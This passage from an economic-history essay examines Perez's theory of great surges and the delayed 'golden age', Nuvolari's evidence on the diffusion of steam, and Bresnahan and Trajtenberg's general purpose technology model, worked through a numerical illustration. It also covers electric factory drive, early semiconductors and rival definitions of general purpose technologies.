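- The big scandals, such as Enron and WorldCom, involved companies outside finance. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which dealt with how managers run corporations and left the financial sector largely alone.
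- China and the former Soviet countries had opened up as places to sell, lend and invest. Their low wages made goods cheaper for Western consumers, and Asian exporters lent much of their surplus back to the United States, where it helped to inflate house prices.

She also finds continuity between the two booms. The volume of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) grew by 457 percent from 1994 to 2000 and by 452 percent from 2001 to 2007. Computers and instant global trading made such products easy to invent and very hard for anyone, including the heads of the banks, to track.

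This persuasively explains why 2000 did not become a turning point, but it leaves the years after 2008 unexplained. That crash was global, the recession was deep and the public was furious, all conditions that Perez says lead to reform. She wrote in 2009 that the second bust was likely to "follow the script", although she warned that resistance from finance could be formidable. In 2012 she thought the pendulum was ready to swing back. In 2017 she wrote that we had yet to emerge from the turning point, and in 2025 she still described the golden age as something that could lie ahead.

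Perez's *Articles and Blogs*, an annotated list of her shorter pieces, sums up a June 2022 blog post on why installation has lasted so long. Three of her reasons concern the nature of the revolution and three concern its context, and the main ones are China and a global financial system that has decoupled from the rest of the economy. Her 2009 paper suggests how each could prolong installation. Demand from China softened the recession that would otherwise have forced governments to act, and global finance is partly beyond the reach of any one government. In the interview with Lebdioui, she puts more of the blame on policy. She says governments met both crashes with "free money to continue the casino", so nobody had to change.

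These reasons may well be right, but they are less convincing as a defence of the theory. Perez holds that a golden age depends on political choices, so whenever one fails to arrive, she can reply that governments have not yet done enough. Unless someone specifies beforehand how much reform is enough and how long it should take to work, no delay could count against her theory. The double bubble also fits poorly with her own definitions. She says that investment concentrates on the new technologies in a major technology bubble, unlike in an ordinary one, but in the 2000s it didn't. A sceptic could say that the technology bubble ended in 2000, that 2008 was an ordinary credit crisis, and that the predicted sequence failed.

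Another possibility is that deployment came and Perez did not recognise it. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) describes the disagreement between her and Ben Thompson, the analyst who writes Stratechery. Thompson admires her work but thinks the ICT revolution moved into deployment after the dot-com crash. Some of Perez's own evidence supports him, because it looks very much like production capital taking the lead. By 2009, she noted, the new giants had plenty of cash and were taking over from outside investors as backers of young firms, whose founders now hoped to sell to Google, Microsoft or Cisco.

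But finance was not restrained and inequality did not fall, which is why Perez thinks deployment is still to come. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "deployment", which she uses both for a change in who directs investment and for a change in who benefits from it. The two changes happened together in the rich democracies after 1945, but there is no obvious reason why they must.

### Is the chronology too neat?

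Perez's pattern rests on only five cases, and not all of them fit it well. The third revolution had several bubbles in distant countries instead of one at home, and Perez herself calls it peculiar. It took a world war to end the crisis in the fourth, and the fifth is incomplete. The remaining two, the canals and the railways, were both British and only about fifty years apart.

It is also easy to fit the dates afterwards. American technology shares boomed and crashed in 1983 and again in 1987, and Perez classes both episodes as minor forerunners of the real bubble. That is reasonable in hindsight, but an observer in 1987 could not have known it. In 2004 Perez treated the crash of 2000 as the end of the real bubble, but by 2009 she counted it as only half of the real crash. If the present boom in AI investment ends in a crash, anyone using her scheme will have to decide how to classify that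 one too. Perez told the magazine strategy+business that each surge had lasted 45 to 60 years. The ICT surge turned 55 in 2026, so on that timetable it should be close to its end, yet it has not had a golden age.

Perez replies that she never meant the model to be so exact. She calls it a heuristic tool, meaning a guide to what historians should look for.

The most detailed criticism comes from the economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari. Nuvolari, in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, argues that the chronology is too rigid because the technologies involved last much longer than fifty years, and in some cases more than a hundred. His main example is steam. He estimates its share of all the plant, machinery and equipment in Britain:

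| Year | Steam's share |
|---|---|
| 1760 | 0.8% |
| 1800 | 2.6% |
| 1830 | 7.9% |
| 1870 | 11.0% |
| 1907 | 12.8% |

On these figures, the share rose fastest between 1800 and 1830, before Perez's age of steam and railways had properly begun, and it was still rising thirty years after that age was supposed to have ended. Steam power in British industry grew from about 1.4 million horsepower in 1870 to 9.1 million in 1907, though the comparison is rough because the earlier figure is for power in use and the later one is for capacity. Steam also spread unevenly across industries, with mining, textiles and metal manufacture still having more than half of it in 1907.

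Nuvolari accepts that technologies are linked, but he prefers to speak of "development blocks", groups of activities that stimulate one another, such as coal, iron, steam engines and machine tools. This is close to what Perez means by interdependence. However, he would fit the blocks into the traditional three industrial revolutions, and he sees a much looser connection between technology and economic performance than she does. He also thinks the idea of "creative destruction" is overstated, because new kinds of firm have usually grown alongside the old ones without destroying them.

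Neo-Schumpeterians reply that critics of long waves are looking at the wrong evidence. Perez had set GDP figures aside when she moved from long waves to great surges, and Perez and Murray Leach hold that more is lost than learned by using such aggregate figures. They study diffusion and how governments and society shape it.

This is a good answer to anyone who looks for fifty-year cycles in output statistics and finds none. Nuvolari accepts that Perez's surges are not meant to be phases of growth, though he points out that she still ties technology to the economy through financial crises. The answer is much weaker against his evidence on steam, because that evidence is about diffusion. The use of steam grew more than sixfold after 1870, so demand for it was clearly not exhausted, yet Perez's explanation of why investors move on starts from the exhaustion of the old opportunities. She could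 reply that old industries live on and modernise, and her list for the third revolution does include steam engines for steel ships, but this doesn't show that the opportunities in steam had run out.

Perez cannot avoid GDP entirely, because calling a period a golden age implies that it is prosperous. At the end of her 2009 paper, she proposes using real GDP, employment and well-being to judge whether a golden age has arrived.

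## What makes a technology general purpose: the three tests and the model behind them

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg study a single technology and the industries that buy it, which is a smaller subject than a great surge. Their three tests for a general purpose technology are pervasiveness, technological dynamism and innovation complementarity. They also model mathematically how the technology's makers and users affect each other, and conclude that ordinary buying and selling will produce too little innovation on both sides.

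### The three tests

Pervasiveness means that many industries use the technology as an input. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg attribute it to a generic function, a basic operation that many products and production systems need. Steam engines and electric motors supply continuous rotary motion, which can drive a loom, a lathe or a printing press. Semiconductors supply binary logic, operations on two-valued signals that engineers can combine into complicated calculations. The industries that buy a general purpose technology, its application sectors, may have nothing else in common. Chips went into televisions, cars, military aircraft and medical scanners.

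The generic function is easier to name in hindsight. The first transistors amplified signals in hearing aids and radios, and had little to do with binary logic. Sharing a function also doesn't make two technologies equally important. Water wheels supplied rotary motion long before steam engines did.

Technological dynamism is the potential for continuing improvement. Intel's 8086 microprocessor of 1978 handled data 16 bits at a time, and its 80386 of 1985 handled 32. In 1991 the industry expected the next generation, the 586, to have two million transistors and at least twice the performance of the 80486, then Intel's most advanced microprocessor. The test is partly a forecast, since observers can measure past improvement but have to guess how much remains.

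Innovation complementarity is the hardest of the three tests to observe. It means that a better general purpose technology raises the return to its users' research, and that progress among the users raises the return to improving the technology. A better microprocessor, for example, can make a carmaker's research more valuable because it lets engineers try engine controls that would not have worked before. Cheaper paint lowers the carmaker's costs but doesn't make its research more valuable, so it doesn't meet the test.

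Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, distinguish general purpose technologies from other useful ones by this feedback between makers and users. They quote Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1995 description of "enabling technologies", which open up opportunities instead of providing finished solutions. Economists call the users' part of the work co-invention, which includes new ways of managing and organising as well as new products.

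### What the electric motor made possible

The electric motor is the standard example of complementarity. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) adds detail to Rosenberg's description of belts and shafts. Until late in the nineteenth century, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole American factory. It turned shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor, which ran all day even if only a few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, all the machines in a room stopped.

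Manufacturers began by replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady used 43 motors this way. Others gave every machine its own motor. This arrangement, called unit drive, became the usual one only after the First World War.

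Energy savings were too small to explain why factories switched to electric drive. Energy was 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, and a factory that switched from steam to group drive typically saved 20 to 25 percent of its coal. Even at the top of both ranges, that is less than 1 percent of total cost. Unit drive saved more energy, but its motors cost more because each had to be powerful enough for the heaviest work its machine might do.

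The gains in output were far larger. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Output had often risen by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric motors even if they had needed several times as much power.

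Most of these gains came from changes that the shafts had prevented:

- Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled shorter distances.
- Overhead cranes could go anywhere in the building, and workers could carry portable power tools to a large workpiece.
- Without belts in the way there was room for better lighting, and less oil and dirt in the air.
- Machines ran at a steadier speed, and operators could change it without leaving their work.
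- A firm could add a new wing without rebuilding its power system.

Crocker's figures come from enthusiasts who described their own factories at engineering meetings, so they probably overstate the average gain. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of at least twenty before fuel savings mattered as much as the gain in output.

Users also influenced suppliers. Steam turbines could generate electricity more cheaply than steam engines, but only on a large scale, so power companies needed more customers to justify the investment. Factories that converted to electric drive provided some of that demand. Toolmakers also had to adapt their machines, which they had designed for belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 percent of their models to individual motors, and one engineer was calling for a complete redesign.

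Steam meets this test less well, at least inside the factory. Devine notes that American manufacturers did not reorganise their factories comparably when they moved from water power to steam. They wanted power in more places and all year round, and they compared direct costs. Better evidence of steam's complementarity comes from railways and steamships, which depended on engines that could move.

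### The one-period model

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model has one producer of the general purpose technology and many application sectors. The producer chooses the technology's quality, z. For a microprocessor, z would include the number of transistors and the clock speed. Firms in each application sector choose the level of their own technology, t (T in the paper), and reach it by spending on research. For makers of personal computers, t would include the effective speed of the finished machine.

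An application sector has to meet three conditions. It must be an actual or potential buyer of the technology, it must be able to profit from research of its own, and its profits must rise with z. Its firms then choose t to make the following as large as possible:

net gain = π(w, z, t) − C(t)

Here w is the price of the technology, π is the sector's gain before research costs, and C is the cost of the research needed to reach t. Innovation complementarity is a condition on π:

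∂²π / ∂z∂t > 0

A sector gains more from a small increase in t when z is larger, so it does more research when the producer improves the technology. The producer earns more from quality when its customers are more advanced, because they buy more, so z also rises with t. A better or cheaper product also attracts more sectors.

All the firms decide at the same time, and each takes the others' decisions as given. They deal at arm's length, meaning they trade at a price but make no agreements about research. This arrangement leads to two externalities.

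The vertical externality is between the producer and each application sector. When a computer maker improves its machines, the chipmaker sells more chips, but the computer maker doesn't count that as a benefit. The chipmaker likewise ignores any value from a better chip that goes to its customers. Inventors often can't capture the full value of their inventions, but here the problem affects both sides, and when one side invests less in innovation, the other has less reason to invest.

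The horizontal externality is between application sectors. If carmakers find new uses for chips, the larger market pays for more chip research, and makers of medical scanners get better chips as a result. The carmakers have no reason to consider that benefit when they decide how much to innovate. Every sector is in the same position, so each would like the others to adopt the technology and innovate more.

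### An illustration with numbers

The following example, which is not from the paper, simplifies the model by replacing the price with a fixed division of the gains. Two identical application sectors each gain z + t + 0.5zt and spend t²/2 on research, while the producer spends 2z². The term 0.5zt is the complementarity, because it makes t worth more when z is higher.

Suppose first that one planner chooses everything. The total surplus is:

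2(z + t + 0.5zt) − t² − 2z²

The surplus is largest when t = 1 + 0.5z and z = 0.5 + 0.25t. Solving these equations gives z = 0.86 and t = 1.43, for a surplus of 2.29.

Now suppose each sector keeps half of its gain and the producer gets the other half, but each side still pays all of its own research costs. The sectors choose t = 0.5 + 0.25z, and the producer chooses z = 0.25 + 0.125t. Both equations hold only at z = 0.32 and t = 0.58, and the surplus falls to 1.45.

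If quality z started at the planner's level of 0.86, sectors that keep only half of their gains would cut t from 1.43 to 0.71. With less advanced customers, the producer would then lower z to 0.34. The sectors would respond by cutting t to 0.58, and the producer would lower z to 0.32, where it settles.

| Arrangement | z | t | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sectors, planner | 0.86 | 1.43 | 2.29 |
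| Two sectors, separate decisions | 0.32 | 0.58 | 1.45 |
| Three sectors, planner | 1.38 | 1.69 | 4.62 |
| Three sectors, separate decisions | 0.49 | 0.62 | 2.74 |

Adding a third sector illustrates the horizontal externality. With separate decisions, its arrival raises z from 0.32 to 0.49 and t from 0.58 to 0.62. Each original sector's net gain rises from 0.33 to 0.44, although neither has paid the newcomer anything. The loss from poor coordination also grows as the technology becomes more general, from 0.84 with two sectors to 1.88 with three.

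Complementarity causes only part of the shortfall. Without the term 0.5zt, separate decisions would still produce only 1.13 of a possible 1.50, because people do less to create a gain if they keep half of it. Complementarity increases the shortfall from 25 to 37 percent. These percentages depend entirely on the numbers chosen and are not estimates of the loss in any real industry.

### Why a better price is not enough

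Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that monopoly pricing is not the root of the problem. If the producer charges only what it costs to make one more unit, users have the right incentive to innovate, but the producer earns nothing to pay for research. If it charges every customer the most that customer would pay, it gets the full return on its own research, but its users keep nothing from theirs.

The same thing happens in the illustration. If the producer gets all the gains, the sectors stop innovating and the surplus falls to 0.50. If the sectors keep everything, z falls to zero and the surplus is 1.00. The best division gives the producer about 41 percent and yields a surplus of 1.47, hardly better than an equal split and far below 2.29.

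This has consequences for policy. When Bresnahan and Trajtenberg were writing, some scholars and industry advocates wanted the American government to help chipmakers through stronger intellectual property rights, limits on foreign competition and looser antitrust rules. Such measures would encourage research by chipmakers, but they could discourage it in every industry that buys chips. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that nobody could judge the measures sensibly by looking at chipmakers alone, though they did not conclude that the measures were wrong.

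Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's result assumes that when quality improves a little, the producer gains no more than its users do. They call this "arguably more plausible" than the alternative. They add that the result may hold without it, but they couldn't establish in which cases. In 1992 they wrote that arm's-length trade means there "will be" too little innovation, too late. In the abstract of the 1995 article, they wrote that it "may result in" this, which fits the argument better.

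### Why innovation may also come late

A one-period model can show that there is too little innovation, but not that it is delayed. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg therefore added a version in which the producer and users take turns. The producer releases a new generation of the technology, users develop products for it, the producer responds to those products, and so on.

The result depends on how well each side can predict the other's next move. If prediction is impossible, each side acts as though the other will stay where it is, and the process ends at the same low levels as in the one-period model. Better forecasts make each step larger and raise the final levels of z and t. The paper represents the ability to predict with a single number, the discount factor, which normally measures how much people care about the future. The paper acknowledges that this is a shortcut and not a proper model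 of uncertainty.

Good forecasts were valuable in the personal computer industry. In 1991, manufacturers knew that Intel's next microprocessor was due late the following year and roughly how powerful it would be, so they could do part of their design work before it arrived, though they needed the actual chip to finish. Intel made some other computer components that earned it no profit because they helped it learn what its customers would want from later microprocessors.

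This assumes that the two sides know about each other. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, considers what happens when they don't. An inventor may understand a new device perfectly but have no idea that somebody in another industry could build on it, especially if that second invention does not exist yet. His model can be put in one line:

expected return = V(A) − r + k × s × V(A,B)

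V(A) is what invention A earns by itself, and r is the cost of the research. V(A,B) is the additional value if someone combines A with invention B, and s is the share of that value that goes to A's inventor. The important term is k, the probability that A's inventor can find B and that the two will fit together. If k is close to zero, the inventor ignores the combination, however valuable.

Once B is on sale, other people can examine it and k rises. Even a crude early product can benefit society beyond what it earns, because it shows people in other industries what is possible. Bresnahan thinks this was very important in the automation of office work, where few inventors knew enough about other firms' needs to plan a general purpose technology in advance.

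### Contracts and dominant firms

One remedy is for producers and users to agree on their research plans. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, a binding contract between the producer and one application sector raises z and every sector's t, including those of sectors that did not sign. In the numerical illustration, if the producer and one sector choose their research levels together, they gain 0.33 between them, while the sector outside the agreement gains 0.17 without committing to anything. Each sector would therefore prefer to let another one sign. Such contracts are also hard to enforce, since neither side can describe in advance exactly what it will invent.

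A supplier can sometimes do part of its customers' work for them. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and provide engineering and installation free of charge. Devine explains that unit drive did not raise productivity automatically, so factories needed help to use it well. The company could recover its costs by selling electricity. This helped address the vertical externality, though it would be less attractive to a supplier whose customers could easily switch to a competitor.

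A dominant firm can also coordinate an industry. For many years, IBM in computers and AT&T in telecommunications could set the direction of their own technology and encourage others to develop products that fitted it. When competition weakened them, firms turned to alliances, consortia and formal standards, and even tried to influence the trade press. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg doubted that these methods could capture most of the benefits of coordination by a dominant firm.

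Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, argue that the coordination that first makes a technology successful can hold it back once it is dominant. Large companies had built their software and their staff's skills around IBM's mainframe computers, so selling them an alternative became very hard. IBM had little reason to risk a radical change. Competition eventually came from minicomputers and workstations, which other firms had developed for customers whom mainframes served badly. These smaller machines could compete for IBM's main customers only after years of improvement in those separate markets.

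Bresnahan and Yin conclude that markets can get around such a bottleneck, but only if the dominant technology fails to meet the needs of some customers who are valuable enough to support an alternative. Growth is slower in the meantime. The case for breaking up a dominant supplier early, or for protecting it for long, therefore depends on whether users currently lose more from a lack of coordination or from a lack of choice.

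### Large early buyers

One big customer can start the feedback between makers and users. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe a customer that wants performance well beyond what anyone can currently supply, will pay a high price, and will take on some of the risk. If the resulting improvements are useful elsewhere, other sectors benefit from a technology they would not have paid to develop.

The best-documented case is the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. According to Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, Texas Instruments developed it in 1958 with little military research funding. But the company expected large military orders, and Mowery compares their effect to that of a prize. Governments bought all the integrated circuits shipped in 1962.

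The Computer History Museum's *1962* records that the guidance computer for the Apollo spacecraft used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, a total of $4 million to $6 million. By 1965 the Minuteman II missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest user of chips.

These orders made chips cheaper for everyone. Mowery cites an estimate that costs fell by 20 to 30 percent each time the total number of devices produced doubled. After three doublings, a chip would cost roughly a third to a half as much. Commercial customers then entered the market, and by 1978 the government share of shipments had fallen to 10 percent.

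The case fits the horizontal externality well, although the mechanism differs a little. In the model, a new buyer helps others by making research more profitable, while much of the benefit with chips came from practice in manufacturing. The military orders clearly brought cheap chips sooner, but they may not have been indispensable. Texas Instruments saw the commercial potential from the beginning and built a small computer to demonstrate it, and we can't know how quickly a commercial market would have developed without the military.

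The American government also paid for research. The National Academies report an estimate that it directly or indirectly funded 40 to 45 percent of industrial semiconductor research between the late 1950s and early 1970s. Mowery gives a lower figure, nearly 25 percent, for federally supported research in the late 1950s. He thinks government purchases shaped the industry at least as much as research funding did. In 1959 new firms received only 22 percent of federal research contracts but made 63 percent of semiconductor sales, and defence agencies were often willing to buy from them.

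Officials also helped knowledge spread. After a 1951 symposium on the transistor at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. A 1956 antitrust settlement led AT&T to license its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates. In terms of Bresnahan's later model, such measures raise k because more people learn what they could build on.

The early buyer does not have to be a government. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call it "only a coincidence" that the large buyer of early chips was public, and point out that IBM and the Bell telephone system also contributed to fundamental advances in microelectronics. In the nineteenth century, railways needed stronger rails, and steamships and locomotives needed boilers that could contain high pressure. Their demand improved metals that many other industries used. The buyer's requirements matter more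 than who owns it. A public agency that orders something with no other use may get what it wants without helping any other sector.

### Could economists measure complementarity?

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proposed a way to look for innovation complementarity in productivity figures. In simplified form, it is:

productivity growth = a + b₁G + b₂U + b₃(G × U)

G is research spending by the producer of the general purpose technology, and U is research spending by its users. The constant a covers technical progress from other sources. If the theory is right, b₁ should be much larger than b₂, because a dollar spent on the shared technology helps every sector, while a dollar spent in one sector mostly helps that sector. b₃ measures complementarity and should be above zero, meaning that research on each side is more productive when the other side does more.

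They also expected b₃ to be high early in a technology's life and to shrink later, as its power to drive growth runs out. Economists could in principle detect this decline without first deciding where one era ends and another begins, whereas Perez's theory of great surges predicts no decline that could be detected this way.

The equation is hard to estimate because researchers would have to identify most of the sectors that use a technology and find out how much each spends on related research. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg did not estimate it themselves, and described the data problems as challenging. Data on research spending would also miss much co-invention. A manager who moved the lathes so that castings no longer crossed the factory twice was doing the kind of work that made electric motors valuable, but no accountant would have recorded it as research.

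## Rival definitions and borderline cases

Most economists still define a general purpose technology by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three tests. The survey *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists them almost unchanged and concludes that AI passes all three. The main alternative comes from Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, who have revised their criteria several times since 1998. Their list of general purpose technologies goes back to the domestication of plants, and some historians doubt that a concept this broad is useful.

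### From three tests to six criteria

Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, set out the four criteria from 1998. A general purpose technology has scope for improvement, a wide variety of uses, and strong links with existing or potential new technologies. It also makes its users' other inputs more productive. This fourth criterion is the main addition to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition, because it covers gains that require no further invention. For instance, cheap lighting can make a night shift worth running with the same machines.

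The three economists' later review, by Bekar and colleagues, has six criteria:

1. The technology develops together with others that support it, as computers and chips do.
2. It makes many later inventions possible or affordable.
3. Some of those inventions transform economic, political or social life.
4. It has no close substitutes.
5. It has many uses, or one use that most of the economy needs.
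6. It starts out crude and becomes more complex.

The requirements about later inventions, wide use and improvement roughly restate the original tests, while those about supporting technologies, social transformation and substitutes are new. Bekar and colleagues also dropped the generic function, partly because people disagree about what it is. The steam engine, for example, at first produced back-and-forth rather than rotary motion, and its most important service may have been power that did not depend on location.

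Cave and colleagues reject the criterion about substitutes. They point out that everyone accepts electricity as a general purpose technology, yet in the 1930s the gas and electricity industries competed hard for British households. Bekar and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that if electricity disappeared, semaphore and fast mail could imperfectly replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the computer. They suggest counting the technologies that would be lost as a rough measure of how general electricity has become. This is sensible, but it turns a yes-or-no criterion into a matter of degree.

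*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives a sixteen-entry version of the 2005 list by Lipsey and his co-authors, which includes writing, iron, the waterwheel, printing, the factory system, lean production and the internet. The list is long partly because Lipsey and his co-authors define technology as knowledge of how to create economic value, which includes ways of organising people. They count the lever as a technology but exclude general principles such as mechanical advantage. They also want to study how general purpose technologies compete with and reinforce one another, which they couldn't do if they listed only one for each era.

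The three-masted sailing ship shows how Bekar and colleagues apply the criteria. Shipbuilders combined three known types of sail with a new kind of hull, which made ocean voyages safer and longer. Ocean trade then encouraged joint-stock companies and marine insurance. They also trace a line from the ship to electric power. Compass errors on Columbus's voyage became a serious problem for navigators, work on magnetism led to William Gilbert's book of 1600, and that book was an early step towards the dynamo. The connection is real, but a historian could probably trace a similar one from other inventions, such as spectacles.

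### Measuring electricity and information technology

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in a handbook chapter also called *General Purpose Technologies*, kept the three original tests and applied them to American data on electricity and information technology (IT). They dated each era from the year the technology reached a 1 percent share in the median industry. They measured electricity by its share of horsepower in fifteen manufacturing industries, and IT by the share of computers and software in the capital of 62 industries. They admitted that 1 percent may not be the right threshold, but it gives both technologies a common standard. They ended an era when adoption leveled off, which for electricity was around 1929. IT was still spreading when their data ended.

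| Test | Electricity, from 1894 | IT, from 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Pervasiveness | Manufacturing industries adopted it at about the same time | Six industries had passed 5 percent by 1975, while some made little use of it until after 1985 |
| Improvement | Relative price fell by a factor of about 10 | Relative price fell by a factor of about 10,000 |
| Innovation among users | Patents per person surged from 1900 to 1930 | A stronger surge after 1977 |

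Jovanovic and Rousseau conclude that electricity was more pervasive, while IT improved faster and led to more innovation. The faster improvement shows in prices, which fell by roughly 20 percent a year for computers over about forty years, compared with roughly 2 percent a year for electricity over about a century.

The price of a kilowatt-hour also leaves out improvements in electric motors. Jovanovic and Rousseau report that electricity became cheaper at about the same pace as equipment in general, which would weaken the case that electricity was special. But for 1902 to 1946 they were comparing electricity with itself, because they had no suitable series of equipment prices and used the price of electricity instead.

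Their evidence on innovation is weaker still. National patent totals rose while each technology was spreading, but this doesn't show that the technology caused the rise. When they compared industries, those that used more electricity did not have significantly more newly listed firms, and the same was true of computers. Fifteen industries are too few to settle the matter, though.

In 2004, Moser and Nicholas tried a more direct measure, tracing which later patents cited earlier ones, and found that electricity patents were less general than chemical patents. Bekar and colleagues reply that a patent for a radio or a computer need not mention its dependence on electricity, and that many elements of the redesigned electric factory were never patented. This is a good defence of electricity, but it also means that patents are a poor measure of innovation complementarity for any technology that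 people take for granted.

Jovanovic and Rousseau accept that most technologies have all three characteristics to some degree. Economists can therefore use the characteristics to rank technologies, but they still have to decide how strongly a technology must show them to count as general purpose.

### The light bulb, the microscope and hybrid corn

Baily and colleagues distinguish the light bulb, the dynamo and the compound microscope by their effects on productivity growth.

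A technology can be used almost everywhere without being a general purpose technology. Nearly everyone needs light to work, and electric bulbs improved visibility and reduced the risk of accidents. Suppose they made every workplace 2 percent more productive and took twenty years to spread. Productivity growth would be about 0.1 percentage points higher for those twenty years. After that, output per hour would stay 2 percent higher, but the bulb would add no further growth.

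The dynamo had a longer effect than the light bulb because it kept improving and its users kept finding new things to do with it, so each round of gains overlapped with the next. The contrast is imperfect, because demand for electric light led to central power stations, which later supplied factories as well. Whether to credit the bulb for this depends on whether we treat it as a separate technology or as part of electricity.

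The compound microscope is an invention of a method of invention, meaning it makes research itself more efficient. The economist Zvi Griliches used almost the same phrase for hybrid corn in 1957. Hybrid corn was a method of breeding a superior variety for each locality, so many local inventions had to follow the original discovery before farmers everywhere could benefit.

Neither example is an obvious general purpose technology. Hybrid corn served one industry, and few businesses outside research needed a microscope. The two categories are easy to confuse, however, because innovation complementarity also makes users' research more productive. The electric motor did this by giving engineers something new to design around, while the microscope gave researchers a better way to find things out. Computers do both, since they are components of many products and can simulate new drugs. Kishtainy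 says that general purpose technologies often involve a new method of invention.

Baily and colleagues argue that inventions of this kind produce a sustained rise in productivity growth because they lower the cost of research. This claim may be too strong for any single instrument. Once biologists have seen most of what a microscope can show, further discoveries may depend on a different tool. The microscope's contribution to growth could then fade, much as the light bulb's did.

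### The railway and the factory system

The railway has only one broad use, transport. Bekar and colleagues therefore offer two definitions. The narrow one requires many uses, while the broad one also accepts a single use that most of the economy needs. They prefer the broad definition, which includes the railway, the printing press and the motor vehicle.

The railway easily meets most of the six criteria, but the requirement of no close substitutes is harder to meet, because canals could also carry coal, though more slowly, where the land suited both. Cave and colleagues describe how the Bridgewater Canal halved the price of coal in Manchester in the eighteenth century. Railways grew out of the wagonways of north-east England, where the steep banks of the Tyne made it hard to get coal down to the river. Bekar and colleagues still count the railway as a general purpose technology, so they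 can't be applying the criterion very strictly.

The factory system is a harder case because it is a form of organisation. As Nuvolari recounts, Stephen Marglin argued in 1974 that some early textile factories used the same spinning jennies and handlooms as cottage workers, so their owners gained from closer supervision and discipline rather than from better machines. David Landes replied that the factory's lasting advantage was that new machinery could develop there. Landes generally has the stronger argument, but both points support counting the factory system as a general purpose technology. Marglin's examples suggest that the organisation mattered separately from the machines, and Landes describes something very like innovation complementarity.

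Even so, the factory system doesn't fit Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model. A chipmaker sells chips and decides how much to spend on improving them, but nobody sells the factory system or earns a profit from making it better. So the model's conclusion that producers and users will both invest too little doesn't directly apply, even if the factory system passes all three tests.

### Does economic history need the concept?

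The economic historian Alexander Field's examples in *A Great Leap Forward* (2011) suggest that generality may be the wrong thing to look for when explaining growth. The cotton gin had a single purpose but arguably had large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but is only slightly better than earlier pens. Field also doubted that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to form a useful category. He thought some economists were wrong to credit the dynamo with making commercial electric power possible, because the critical innovation was the steam turbine.

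Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen does not qualify as a general purpose technology because it has close substitutes. Under their theory, the cotton gin can be important without being general purpose. On the dynamo, they say that electricity was a growing body of knowledge about how to generate and distribute power, not a single device. They also defend categories with unclear boundaries, since economists usefully distinguish monopoly from competition even though an industry can have anywhere from one firm to thousands.

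This addresses the case of the pen, and the point about unclear boundaries is fair. But accepting the cotton gin example means that a list of general purpose technologies is not a list of the inventions that contributed most to growth, so economists need separate evidence of how much each one contributed.

Nuvolari questions what counts as one technology. Around the start of the nineteenth century, high-pressure steam engines brought a new body of engineering knowledge. Engineers in mining, manufacturing and shipping then improved the engines along largely separate lines, and some improvements made for one use did not work in others. This fits poorly with Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory, which relies on one industry's demand improving a technology that others share.

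Economists could treat each major version of the steam engine as a separate general purpose technology. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg, for example, single out the Corliss engine in their work on American manufacturing. But this approach requires a rule for deciding which versions qualify, and Nuvolari thinks nobody has supplied one. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, already worried that the concept was "getting out of hand". They suggested that some items on the longer lists of general purpose technologies might be parts of a deeper breakthrough.

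### Is the definition circular?

Cave and colleagues call generality of purpose "essentially tautological, given the name". The tautology is harmless, since any definition of a general purpose technology has to mention generality. Circularity is a more serious problem if economists include large economic effects in the definition, because they then can't present it as a discovery that general purpose technologies have such effects.

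Bekar and colleagues make this criticism of Jovanovic and Rousseau, whom they quote as requiring "a protracted aggregate impact". Bekar and colleagues leave effects on GDP and productivity out of their own criteria. They count the laser as a general purpose technology. Astronomers, hospitals and shops all use it, but it did not disrupt the wider economy and, in their view, fitted easily into existing arrangements.

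However, the laser is hard to reconcile with their requirement that some of the resulting inventions be transformative. They take this to mean a significant effect on the economy's structure, yet say that lasers needed no major structural change. Their definition is less circular than the one they criticise, but it still includes some of the consequences that economists want to explain.

In a 2014 paper, Ristuccia and Solomou found that electricity brought only modest productivity gains. They concluded that the theory of general purpose technologies either describes technologies that don't exist or repeats familiar truths about big inventions. Bekar and colleagues answer that Ristuccia and Solomou were testing a prediction that is no longer part of the theory. Early models did predict a productivity slowdown followed by a surge, but some of them assumed that only one general purpose technology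 was in use at a time.

In 2011 Carlaw and Lipsey simulated an economy with several general purpose technologies at once. New ones had no consistent connection with slowdowns or surges in growth, because their effects often cancelled out. But when they allowed no more to arrive, growth slowed and eventually stopped. A technology can matter without causing a surge. Suppose that investing in more of the same machines would reduce the return on capital from 8 percent to 6 percent. If a new technology keeps the return at 8 percent, the statistics show no surge, but the economy is better off than it would have been without the technology.

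The argument is coherent, but growth ends in the simulation because of an assumption that existing technologies eventually run into diminishing returns, so that result is not independent evidence. The argument also makes the theory harder to refute, since neither a surge nor its absence would count against the theory.

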